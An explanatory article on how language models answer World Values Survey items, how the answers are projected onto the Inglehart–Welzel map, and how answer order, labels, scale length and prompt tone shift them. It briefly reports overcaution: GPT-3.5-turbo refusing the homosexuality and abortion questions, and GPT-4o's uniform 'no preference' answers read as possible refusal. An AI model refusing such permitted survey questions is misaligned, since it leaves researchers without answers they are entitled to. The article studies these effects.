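# Prompt sensitivity and refusals when language models answer World Values Survey questions

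## From ten survey answers to a point on the map

The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international survey of people's beliefs and priorities that social scientists have run in waves since 1981. Researchers have recently put some of its questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the answers with those of national populations. They usually plot the result on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a chart with two axes on which every country is a single point. A model appears beside Finland if its answers produce roughly the same two scores as the Finnish average.

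The method needs only ten forced-choice questions, which respondents must answer by picking from listed options or a numbered scale. Models often change their answers when a researcher rewords the question, reorders the options or alters the tone of the instructions. Some models decline the most contested questions. How much either problem affects a model's position on the map depends on the arithmetic that turns the ten answers into two coordinates.

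### The survey and its two axes

The WVS questionnaire has about 250 questions, which national teams put to representative samples in their own countries. By its seventh wave the project had covered 97 countries with almost 90 per cent of the world's population, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page. A sister project, the European Values Study, asks many of the same questions in Europe. The map's human data come from the two surveys merged, known as the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS).

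The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the map. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left (order, economic security, conformity) to self-expression values on the right (participation, tolerance, trust, well-being). Its vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom, where religion, national pride and obedience matter a lot, to secular-rational values at the top. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) links the vertical axis to the shift from farming to industry and the horizontal axis to the later shift to a knowledge economy. *WVS Cultural Map* (World Values Survey Association, 2023) describes the same axes in terms of how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society and how free individuals are from family obligations when they plan their lives.

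Countries' positions on the map are stable over time. Inglehart and Welzel report that national scores in one wave correlate with scores in the next at .95 on the horizontal axis and .92 on the vertical, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Using a different response scale also makes little difference. The WVS asks about life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 and the Gallup World Poll on a scale from 0 to 10, and across 97 countries the two sets of national averages correlate at .94. But these are averages over many people, and the answers of a single respondent of any kind are not necessarily as stable.

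### The ten items

The two dimensions show up in many WVS questions. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the survey's variables, says five indicators per axis are enough to reproduce them. The table below lists the ten indicators with their codes in the IVS file. The last column gives the correlation between a society's average on the item and its score on the axis, which the guide reports for 65 societies surveyed in the 1990 and 1996 waves.

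| Item | Code | Permitted answers | Correlation with its axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survival to self-expression** | | | |
| Happiness | A008 | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) | .81 |
| Trust in people | A165 | Most people can be trusted, or one must be very careful | .56 |
| Signing a petition | E025 | Have done, might do, would never do | .77 |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | F118 | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | .78 |
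| Post-materialism | Y002 | Two national goals out of four, scored 1 to 3 | .86 |
| **Traditional to secular-rational** | | | |
| Importance of God | F063 | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | .91 |
| Respect for authority | E018 | More of it would be good, don't mind, bad | .72 |
| Justifiability of abortion | F120 | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | .78 |
| National pride | G006 | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud) | .78 |
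| Autonomy | Y003 | Up to five qualities for children out of eleven, scored −2 to 2 | .88 |

Two of the items are small indices. For post-materialism, the respondent picks the most important and next most important of four aims for the country: maintaining order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Order and prices count as materialist. Picking both scores 1, picking one scores 2 and picking neither scores 3.

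The autonomy index uses four of the eleven qualities on a list of things children might learn at home. Independence and determination raise the score, while religious faith and obedience lower it. The score runs from −2 to 2, the range that *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists. A respondent who chooses good manners, hard work, tolerance, imagination and unselfishness therefore scores 0, and so does one who chooses independence and obedience.

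Several items assume that the respondent has a life to report on. The petition item is about what the respondent has done, the happiness item is about how the respondent feels, and the item on God is about how much God matters "in your life". The national pride item assumes a nationality, which the interviewer fills in when surveying people ("How proud are you to be French?"). The usual version for language models has only "your nationality", so the model has to supply one. The post-materialism item refers to the aims of "this country" without naming a country.

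*Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes a related point about the WVS as a whole, that some questions are much more about the respondent's experience than their values. For people, this hardly matters to the map, because experience and values correlate closely enough across nations to form an axis. But a model has never signed a petition, so any answer it gives to that question is role-play. Three of the five items on the horizontal axis (happiness, petitions, post-materialism) have some version of this problem. The questions about abortion, homosexuality and authority don't, because a respondent can have an opinion on them without relevant personal experience.

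### The projection

The items have different scales, so the first step is to standardise them. For each item the researcher subtracts the mean from the answer and divides by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

z = (answer − mean) / standard deviation

A z of 2 means that the answer lies two standard deviations above the mean, whatever the original scale was.

The second step is principal component analysis (PCA). This procedure finds the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that varies most across the data, and then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. Researchers then usually apply a varimax rotation, which turns the two axes together until each item weighs heavily on one of them and lightly on the other. Each coordinate is then a sum of the form

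PC = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

with one set of weights for PC1 and another for PC2. The last step stretches and shifts the two scores to the published scale of the map:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

To place a language model on the map, the researcher standardizes its ten answers using the means and standard deviations of the human data, then applies the weights computed from the same data. The model's answers therefore don't affect the axes. A respondent who is average on every item has a z-score of 0 on each and lands at (0.38, −0.01).

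The studies differ on whether they standardise individual people's answers or country averages, and the choice matters a good deal. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) standardised individual answers in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, the study that set the procedure for language models. They ran the PCA on 393,536 responses from the survey waves between 2005 and 2022, gave each person two scores, and then averaged the scores within countries. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the official map in the same order, with factor scores first and survey-weighted national averages afterwards. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, averaged first. They computed the mean answers for each of 88 countries with complete data, standardised those means, and ran the PCA on the 88 rows.

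Both teams then applied the same rescaling constants. But a standard deviation among people differs in size from a standard deviation among country averages, so one map unit probably represents a different distance in each version, even though the axes have the same names.

The two components also account for less of the variation between individuals (39 per cent across the ten items in Tao and colleagues' data) than between countries (more than 70 per cent, according to Inglehart and Welzel). Averaging over a national sample removes most of what is peculiar to each person, which leaves a much clearer pattern. In defending the use of national averages, Inglehart and Welzel stress that a relationship between societies need not hold between individuals. The same caution applies to language models. Across nations, acceptance of homosexuality goes with trust and with signing petitions, but it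 may not do so in one model's answers. If it doesn't, the model's horizontal coordinate combines answers that have little to do with one another.

Instead of using PCA weights, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, standardise each component, set its sign so that higher values always point toward the secular-rational or self-expression end, and take the plain average on each axis. They chose this rule because anyone can apply it identically to survey respondents and to models, so that a gap between the two reflects the answers and not the scoring.

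Daryani and colleagues weight the components equally and count the four scored child qualities separately, which makes thirteen components in all. If the items stay on their usual axes, one question about children supplies four of the eight components on the vertical axis. The resulting units are also different again, with the average country only 0.40 from the centre.

### One step on a four-point item

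The happiness question shows how the choice of reference sample affects a model's score. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue entry *World Values Survey* (2024) gives the American answers from 2017: 662 people said they were very happy, 1,602 quite happy, 291 not very happy and 33 not at all happy. With these answers coded from 1 to 4 in that order, the mean is 1.88 and the standard deviation 0.64. The table adds six more samples, four from similar catalogue entries and two from the World Database of Happiness' *Study World Values Survey (2022)* pages, whose coding is reversed to match.

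| Sample | Mean answer | Standard deviation among people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 2022 | 1.65 | 0.62 | IHSN |
| Libya, 2022 | 1.74 | 0.66 | IHSN |
| Netherlands, 2022 | 1.84 | 0.61 | World Database of Happiness |
| United States, 2017 | 1.88 | 0.64 | IHSN |
| Cyprus, 2019 | 1.89 | 0.75 | IHSN |
| Slovakia, 2022 | 1.91 | 0.56 | World Database of Happiness |
| Czechia, 2022 | 2.02 | 0.57 | IHSN |

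Within each sample, people differ by around 0.6 of a point. The seven averages differ far less, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 around a mean of 1.85.

Suppose a model answers "quite happy" (2) under one wording and "very happy" (1) under another. That shift is about 1.6 standard deviations of individual people's answers, which is not unusual, but about 8 standard deviations of the seven country means. "Quite happy" is a little over one standard deviation to the unhappy side of the average country, and "very happy" is seven to the happy side. In practice no country could have a mean of 1, because every respondent would have to say "very happy". A model that answers in whole numbers also cannot match a typical country mean such as 1.85.

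The effect on the map depends on the weight of the item. The correlations in the guide allow a rough estimate. If each item counted only toward its own axis, the weight of happiness would be its correlation divided by the sum of the squared correlations of all five items on that axis:

0.81 / (0.81² + 0.56² + 0.77² + 0.78² + 0.86²) ≈ 0.28

One step on the happiness scale would then shift x by 8.3 × 0.28 × 1.81, or about 4.2 map units, if answers are standardized against the country means. Standardizing against the individual answers, with the same weight, would reduce the shift to about 0.8.

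The figure of 4.2 is surely too high for a real map. Happiness varies more around the world than across these seven samples, most of which are European, and the correlations come from older waves than the counts. If the true spread of country means were twice as large, about 0.25 (an illustrative number), the same step would still cover four standard deviations and about two map units.

Other items behave differently. The trust question has only two options, so changing the answer covers the whole distance from a country where everyone trusts strangers to one where nobody does. Moving one point on the ten-point question about God matters less, because the steps are smaller and countries are far apart. Inglehart and Welzel report that the share of people who call God very important ranges from 3 to 98 per cent. They also state that differences between countries are much larger than those within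 them. That may be right for religion or for the axes as a whole, but in these seven samples, happiness varies more within countries than between them.

Models end up in odd places under the country-means version. Nguyen and Ahmad marked two models at the top edge of their chart because the true positions were off the scale. They also point out that the projection discards information, so two models with identical coordinates may disagree on individual items. For example, an answer reporting more happiness can offset one reporting less trust, leaving the point on the map unchanged.

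### How Tao and colleagues questioned the GPT models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield "1" on one run and "2" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token each time (greedy decoding), and repeated runs give nearly the same text. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly instead of the text.

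In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. They set the temperature to 0 and did not repeat identical prompts. Instead, they varied the description of the respondent so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. The basic version was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Nine others replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person", "individual" or "world citizen". For every model except GPT-3, the description went into the system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's message. They tested GPT-3 with only the basic version because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

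After the description, the prompt gave the survey question, its scale, and an instruction to reply with only the score or option, without giving reasons. The team adjusted these formatting instructions for each item until the models reliably complied. When a model wrapped a valid answer in extra text, they extracted the answer by hand. This kept unparseable responses, which software cannot read as a choice, separate from refusals, in which the model declines to choose. Automatic scoring can easily confuse the two. Refusals were rare in this study. Only GPT-3.5-turbo refused, and only on the questions about homosexuality and abortion.

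The team computed a position for each of the ten descriptions and averaged them. They then measured the straight-line distance from each model to each of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21), GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21), and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24). GPT-4 was closest to Australia, but farther away (0.86). Jordan was the most distant country for all four models, at between 4.10 and 5.14.

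All five models fell on the self-expression side. They differed more on the vertical axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. Tao and colleagues concluded that the models' answers lean toward the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Later teams have used the same method to place other models on the map.

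The article's main results are distances and a plotted map. Nguyen and Ahmad quote a reference position of (3.35, 0.50) from it, but they describe that point as the average of the GPT models in one passage and as GPT-4o alone in another. This discrepancy matters to anyone checking a replication against that point.

### Who the "average human being" is

A model told to answer as an average human being could respond in at least two ways. It could answer much as it would without the persona, giving whatever answer its training makes most natural, which is roughly what people mean by the model's own view. Or it could follow the instruction literally and estimate what most people would say. The ten descriptions don't settle which is intended. "An average person" leans toward an estimate, "an individual" hardly does, and "a world citizen" suggests someone rather cosmopolitan. Tao and colleagues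 saw no systematic pattern in how particular descriptions affected the answers, though they add that ten variants are not a comprehensive test.

If the models were estimating the average person's answers, they did it badly. The average respondent is at (0.38, −0.01), about three map units from the reference position that Nguyen and Ahmad quote. The IVS average differs somewhat from the world average because national sample sizes are not proportional to population, but a population-weighted average is very unlikely to be near Finland either.

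Some of the error would occur even if a model's estimates were perfect, because each answer has to be one of the survey's options. The mean happiness answer was 1.85, for example, but a model would have to answer 2, and on trust it would have to give the majority's answer. Rounding all ten answers this way could move even a perfect estimator some way from the centre. But rounding seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, or why all five models landed on the same side.

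The models can produce answers that differ from their default. Tao and colleagues repeated the exercise with a country added to the description, for example asking for an average human being born and living in Jordan. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan on the map fell from 4.10 to 0.36, and its average distance across all countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

Finland showed the opposite pattern, with GPT-4o 0.20 from the Finnish average when no country was named and 2.43 from it when told to answer as a Finn. So the default position was not GPT-4o's portrayal of a Finn, and its closeness to Finland is no evidence that the model represents Finns well. This fits the "own view" reading somewhat better than the estimate reading but doesn't prove it, because a model's estimate of the average human might be skewed toward the people who write most of the English text on the internet.

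Depending on the reading, a point near Finland is either a bias in the model's own answers or a factual mistake about humanity, which better information might correct. Daryani and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with a baseline prompt that refers to "a population of adults" and asks the model for the share of people who would choose each option. An average calculated from those shares can be 1.85, so this also removes the whole-number problem. However, such a prompt elicits only the model's belief about people, not its own answer to the question.

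## Experiments that change answer order, labels and scale length

A survey designer can list four options from "very important" to "not at all important" or in the opposite order, ask for a number or for the words, and include or omit a middle option. None of these choices changes what the question is about, so a model's answers should hardly change if they express a stable view of its own or a stable estimate of what people think. Several teams have tested this, mostly with questions from the WVS or similar surveys.

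### Reversed lists and numbered answers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They took their questions from a dataset that combines WVS and Pew Research survey items, and kept the 180 with four-point scales and complete answers from 15 countries. They set the temperature to 0, ran each query three times and averaged the results.

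In one comparison, the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. A question about the importance of religion ran first from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"), and then from 1 ("not at all important") to 4 ("very important"). In another, they kept the options the same but asked the model to reply with either the number only or the exact text of its chosen option.

The researchers then put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on a four-point item is 0.33. They compared the shifts in the models' answers with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of a step. All five models gave significantly different answers when the format changed. The average shift was often larger than 0.114, which means that a trivial change to the list of answers often moved a model further than a typical country lies from the international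 average.

Their formula for the shift is odd because it multiplies the mean in each condition by that condition's share of the sample before subtracting. With equal numbers in both conditions, this gives half the difference between the means. If they applied the formula as written, the real shifts were twice as large as reported.

These are not the ten map items, and Khan and colleagues did not place any model on the map. Of the map items, only happiness and national pride have four options, so the experiment doesn't cover the format of the ten-point items or the trust question. The yardstick is also an average over many topics. For happiness, the seven country means have a standard deviation of only about 0.04 on the same 0-to-1 scale, so a shift of 0.114 would be nearly three times as large. The same shift would matter much less for the question about God, where countries differ a lot.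 Reversing the lists would probably move a model on the map, but the distance is hard to predict because shifts on different items can add up or cancel in the projection.

### Which changes mattered most on WVS questions

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models on 62 questions from ten thematic categories, all taken from the WVS. They asked each model every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered forms, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters, to Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro.

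Some alterations affected the answer options. The team reversed their order, removed "don't know", added or removed a middle category, or appended a plea not to refuse. Other alterations changed the question itself, through typos, synonyms or a full paraphrase. One version combined a paraphrase with reversed options.

All nine models showed a recency bias, favouring the option listed last. When the reversal moved an option from the top of the list to the bottom, the models chose it much more often. The largest increase was for Llama-3.1-8B, which chose the same option more than 20 times as often. A 20-fold increase can be a rise from 0.5 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 40 per cent, depending on the starting point, so the direction of the change is more informative than the ratio. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that a later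 version of the study covers 18 models and finds the recency bias in almost all of them.

Rupprecht and colleagues ranked the alterations by how often a model's 25 answers to a question had exactly the same distribution before and after the change. The paraphrase with a reversed list had the largest effect in eight of the nine models. Among the changes to the options alone, reversing the list and adding or removing a middle category had larger effects than removing "don't know" or adding the plea. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro often reproduced their original distribution on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on fewer than 5 per cent. Most models were also less consistent on longer scales.

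However, an exact match is a very strict test. The team sampled at the models' default temperatures, so two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt would also differ somewhat. This random variation breaks exact matches more often when there are ten options and when the model is small, since small models' answers varied more from run to run. It probably explains some of the apparent effect of scale length and model size.

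### Labels, positions and midpoints

Reversing the list of answers can change a model's choice because the model may assign extra probability to a particular label, such as "A" or "1", whatever text follows it, or may favour a position, such as the top or bottom of the list. A tendency to choose or avoid the middle of the scale would not explain the change, because the middle stays in the same place when the list is reversed.

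Much of the early evidence on labels comes from exam questions, where researchers can spread the correct answers evenly across the letters. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review one such experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2024). On 1,000 balanced questions, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent, while GPT-3.5-Turbo leaned toward C, at 32.3 per cent. Moving the letters to different positions changed the imbalance very little, but removing them cut it from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, on Zheng and colleagues' measure. This suggests that the labels contributed more to the imbalance than the positions did, at least in those models.

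Models can show order bias and label bias in the same experiment. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which models judged which of two sets, such as two groups of countries, was more similar to a reference set. Across 5,447 prompts, the models chose the option listed first 63 per cent of the time and "B" over "C" 74 per cent of the time. Without bias, both figures would be 50 per cent.

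Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 43 models leaned toward answer "A" on survey questions, even when the options were in random order. After the researchers adjusted for order and label effects, the models' choices were close to random, as Didenko and colleagues also report. A model that answered the happiness question at random would average 2.5, which is much unhappier than any of the seven countries in the happiness table. Its position on the map would reflect the width of the scales more than any values.

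The table below illustrates how these habits move an average. Suppose that, if the list had no influence, a model would answer 2 ("quite happy") on the four-point happiness item and 8 on the ten-point item about abortion. Suppose also that a habit decides one answer in five. The mean is then

0.8 × (answer without the habit) + 0.2 × (answer the habit produces)

Neither item has a middle option, so attraction to the middle means splitting answers between the two central ones (2.5 or 5.5 on average). Avoidance of the middle means going to the nearer end (1 or 10). The table gives every answer in the survey's usual coding, even where the prompt numbered the options differently. "Reversed" means the options are listed backwards with their original numbers, and "renumbered" means they are listed backwards but numbered from 1 at the top.

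| Habit | 4-point, usual list | 4-point, reversed | 4-point, renumbered | 10-point, usual list | 10-point, reversed | 10-point, renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Chooses label "1" | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Chooses first option listed | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Chooses last option listed | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
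| Moves to the middle | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Moves to the nearer end | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Khan and colleagues renumbered the answers after reordering them, so the first option was always "1". Their results therefore can't distinguish a habit of choosing "1" from a habit of choosing the first option. Rupprecht and colleagues also describe renumbering in their methods, but in the worked example in their appendix, each answer keeps its original number. If they followed the example, the recency bias they found is a preference for later positions, but if they renumbered, it could equally be a preference for high numbers.

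Changing the order cannot detect attraction to the middle or avoidance of it, because those rows stay the same. Averaging over the usual and reversed lists (counterbalancing) removes the dependence on position, but in this example the resulting means are 2.1 and 7.5, the same as attraction to the middle would produce.

The gap of 0.6 between answer orders on the happiness item comes to about half a map unit, more than twice GPT-4o's distance from Finland. This estimate uses the rough weights from earlier, with answers standardised against individual people as in Tao and colleagues' study.

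At temperature 0, a model gives its most probable answer, so a response bias changes the answer only if it makes a different option the most probable. The answer then moves by at least one step on the scale. A weak bias may therefore leave nine items unchanged and change the tenth.

### Scale length and the neutral option

Khan and colleagues tested scale length on a task very different from a values survey. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters from applicants for technology jobs in pairs with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 letters for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters on scales of 4, 5 or 6 points.

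The mean ratings changed with scale length, significantly on five of the six dimensions. The standard deviation among the three means was between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on the dimension. Changing the role in the prompt (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) produced standard deviations of up to 0.37, so scale length had a fairly weak influence here.

Some of the effect may also come from the rescaling. "Very likely" is the top option on the 4-point and 5-point scales but the fifth on the 6-point scale, below "extremely likely". A rater whose opinion never changed and who always answered "very likely" would have mean scores of 1, 1 and 0.8 after rescaling. The standard deviation of those means is 0.09, as large as the biggest effect in the experiment.

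Adding a middle option has a clearer effect. When Rupprecht and colleagues turned four-point WVS scales into five-point ones, the average answers of all nine models moved toward the centre. With eleven options, every model except Llama-3.2-1B chose the middle one significantly more often than any other. The shift between otherwise identical four- and five-point questions is better evidence of bias than the eleven-option result, which could also come from a model having moderate views.

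Khan and colleagues report a more extreme case. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, based on forced choices between saving people from one country and people from another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two scales. The four-point scale required GPT-4o to favour one country, strongly or somewhat, and the five-point scale added "no preference" in the middle. They asked about every pair in both directions, in three trials.

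GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, broadly as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that such preferences result largely from how the researcher asks the question.

Because the researchers asked about each pair in both directions, a simple habit of choosing the first option would cancel out, so the unequal scores on the four-point scale probably reflect something about the countries. GPT-4o may have slight leanings that only matter when it can't choose a neutral option. Or training may have taught it to avoid comparing the worth of lives, and the neutral option is an acceptable way to do so. In that case, "no preference" is closer to a refusal than to a measurement of indifference. The experiment doesn't settle which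 explanation is right.

Most of the map items avoid the problem because the four-point and ten-point scales have no exact midpoint. The exception is respect for authority, which includes "don't mind" as an answer. A model that often picks the neutral option would get a middling score on that item for reasons unrelated to authority.

### Results from newer models

Most of the models above date from early 2025 or before, and option order seems to matter less in some newer ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models change their verdicts, includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini. In its screening test, each model judged each item 33 times, 21 with the options in one order and 12 in the other. Listing an option first raised its share of the answers by only 2.1 percentage points. All 33 answers were the same for 82.7 per cent of model-item pairs. Changing which letter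 stood for which verdict had no effect.

GPT-5-mini was a large exception on follow-up questions. It favored the first option by 15.8 points when asked to restate its view in an open-ended format, but favored the last option by 23.3 points in a yes/no format and by 12.9 points in a forced choice. Because the direction of the bias changed with the format even within one model, applying a single order correction to all items is risky.

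Smaller open models can still be sensitive to labels. In a pilot with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Kang found that swapping the two answers' labels materially changed the results for several pairs of questions.

Consistency also depends on the question. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026), which tested value-laden multiple-choice questions in several languages, reports that larger instruction-tuned models are more consistent overall, but that answers agreed completely within and between models on some questions and split on others. A model's average robustness score may therefore hide one or two unstable items, which could be enough to move the model's position on a map built from ten items.

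### The order of successive questions

Earlier questions can also influence the answers to later ones. Kang gives a well-known human example from a Gallup poll of September 1997. Half of the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then answered the same question about Al Gore, while the other half started with Gore. Clinton's rating was 50 per cent when he came first and 57 per cent when he came second. The corresponding figures for Gore were 68 and 60 per cent. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when each man came first and 3 points when each came second.

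*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated a similar influence in 22 open-weight models. Armstrong wrote yes/no questions about 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", and combined them into 3,600 ordered pairs. He prompted each model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, inserted either "Yes" or "No" as its answer to the first question, and measured its answer to the second.

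The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from the inserted one. Armstrong measured that difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

coupling = log-odds of a second "yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of a second "yes" after "No"

With a coupling of 1, for example, the probability of a second "yes" could be 50 per cent after a first "no" and 73 per cent after a first "yes". A negative coupling means that a second "yes" is less likely after a first "yes" than after a first "no".

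In every model, removing a single direction from the internal activations left at most 17 per cent of the coupling between the two answers. But the direction's effect on the second answer varied between models and questions, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt reversed the pattern in the components that pass the signal on. It would therefore be difficult to predict whether an earlier answer will make a later one more or less similar to it.

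For the map, this matters if a researcher puts all ten questions into one conversation. A model's answer about God could then affect its answer about abortion, and the two items would no longer be separate pieces of evidence. Starting a new conversation for each item prevents this, but it differs from the human survey, where respondents answer the whole questionnaire in sequence and earlier answers can affect later ones.

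Question order can have a moderate practical effect. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini answered a media survey as 1,144 invented Koreans, with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. Randomising the question order reduced the average error against the real survey from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and individual items shifted by as much as the overall error. But the model overestimated and underestimated the same things in both versions, which suggests that question order explained only a small part of its mistakes.

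### Whether people show the same effects

People show order effects too, and surveys of them are still useful, so an order effect doesn't by itself prove that a model has no views. But this comparison is a weaker defense of a model's position on the cultural map.

If respondents in every country saw the options in the same order and leaned equally toward the last one, all national averages would shift by the same amount, and subtracting the mean would remove the shift. This would also remove a model's lean only if it had the same direction and size, so the reply depends on models resembling people quite closely.

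Tjuatja and colleagues tested this resemblance in an early study of response biases in language models. They altered survey questions in ways known to bias people and checked whether the models' answers changed in the same direction. They also made changes that people normally ignore, such as typos, to see whether the models ignored them too. Rupprecht and colleagues built on this design.

Studies disagree on whether models favour early or late options. Rupprecht and colleagues found that models favoured late ones. They had expected the opposite because models receive text, and people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late options when they hear one. The models in the Columbia Business School experiment did favour the first option, while GPT-5-mini favoured early options in some cases and late options in others. People also tend to move toward the middle of the scale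 when "don't know" is missing, but Rupprecht and colleagues found no model that did so consistently.

There is less evidence on how the size of these effects compares between people and models. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave both groups the same text-classification tasks with the same changes to the instructions. Both were sensitive to new label sets and formats. Reversing the label order or adding typos affected people less than it affected the models. This is the most direct comparison available, though classifying texts differs from reporting one's values.

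*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares question-order effects in models and people, using an experiment about affordable housing near or far from the respondent's home. Reversing the near and far questions shifted the main estimate by 0.37 for Qwen and Llama, 0.16 for Mistral and 0.10 for Gemma 3. The human shift was 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero. But its confidence interval reached at least 0.17 on either side of zero, so people could be about as sensitive as Mistral or Gemma. The study didn't directly test the difference between models and people.

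Human order effects also follow a pattern that may be hard to find in models. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the share of respondents who gave different answers about the two men was 22.1 per cent in one order and 22.5 per cent in the other, although the ratings of each man moved by up to eight points. Researchers have found this near-equality, called the QQ equality, across 72 datasets.

Kang tried to test whether question order affects Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as it affects people, by reading the probabilities of the two answers. The model gave almost all the probability to one answer for 17 of 18 question pairs when asked directly, and for 7 of 8 when told to answer as a survey respondent. In a human sample, question order can change the answers of eight people in a hundred. With probabilities this extreme, reversing the order will usually either leave the model's answer unchanged or switch it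 completely, so the shift would not match the human one in size even if it went in the same direction.

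## Measurements of how far wording and tone move a model on the map

Most experiments on answer order and scale length used survey questions other than the ten that determine a model's position on the map, so they give only a rough idea of how far its point would move. Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability on those ten questions. They kept each question and its options fixed and changed only the instruction before it, which told the model who it was and how to answer.

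Nguyen and Ahmad questioned twelve models in English in May and July 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 run only on their developers' servers. The other nine are open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They include Mistral-7B from France, Yi-6B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 from China, and AceGPT-7B, which was built for Arabic speakers. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 dates from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

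Each model answered each item under 30 instructions, which combined three tones with the ten descriptions of the respondent that Tao and colleagues used. Instructions in the standard tone tell the model only that it is, for example, an average human being "responding to the following survey question". The friendly tone adds an invitation, such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective". Nguyen and Ahmad call the third tone combative, though it is more blunt than hostile. One version tells the model to answer "directly and decisively".

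They also repeated one prompt, the standard tone with "an average human being", ten times with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in sampling, so changing it can change the answer to the same prompt. In total, they ran 40 queries for each of the 120 combinations of model and item, or 4,800 queries.

### How the noise-to-signal ratio works

For each model and item, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate two kinds of noise:

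seed noise = standard deviation of the model's answers across the 10 seeds

prompt noise = standard deviation of the model's answers across the 30 instructions

For each item they also calculate how much the models differ from one another:

between-model spread = standard deviation of the models' average answers

The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) compares the noise with the spread:

NSR = (seed noise + prompt noise) / between-model spread

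An NSR of 0 means that the model gave the same answer with every seed and instruction. At an NSR of 1, the noise is as large as the typical gap between a model and the panel average, so a researcher can learn little from a single answer about whether the model differs from the others. Nguyen and Ahmad count any value above 1 as a failure.

GPT-4o's answers on post-materialism, the item about national goals, are a clear failure. Its seed noise is 0.42, its prompt noise is 1.14 and the between-model spread is 0.67:

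(0.42 + 1.14) / 0.67 ≈ 2.3

GPT-4o's answers to this one item therefore vary more than twice as much as the models differ from each other, and most of that variation comes from the instruction.

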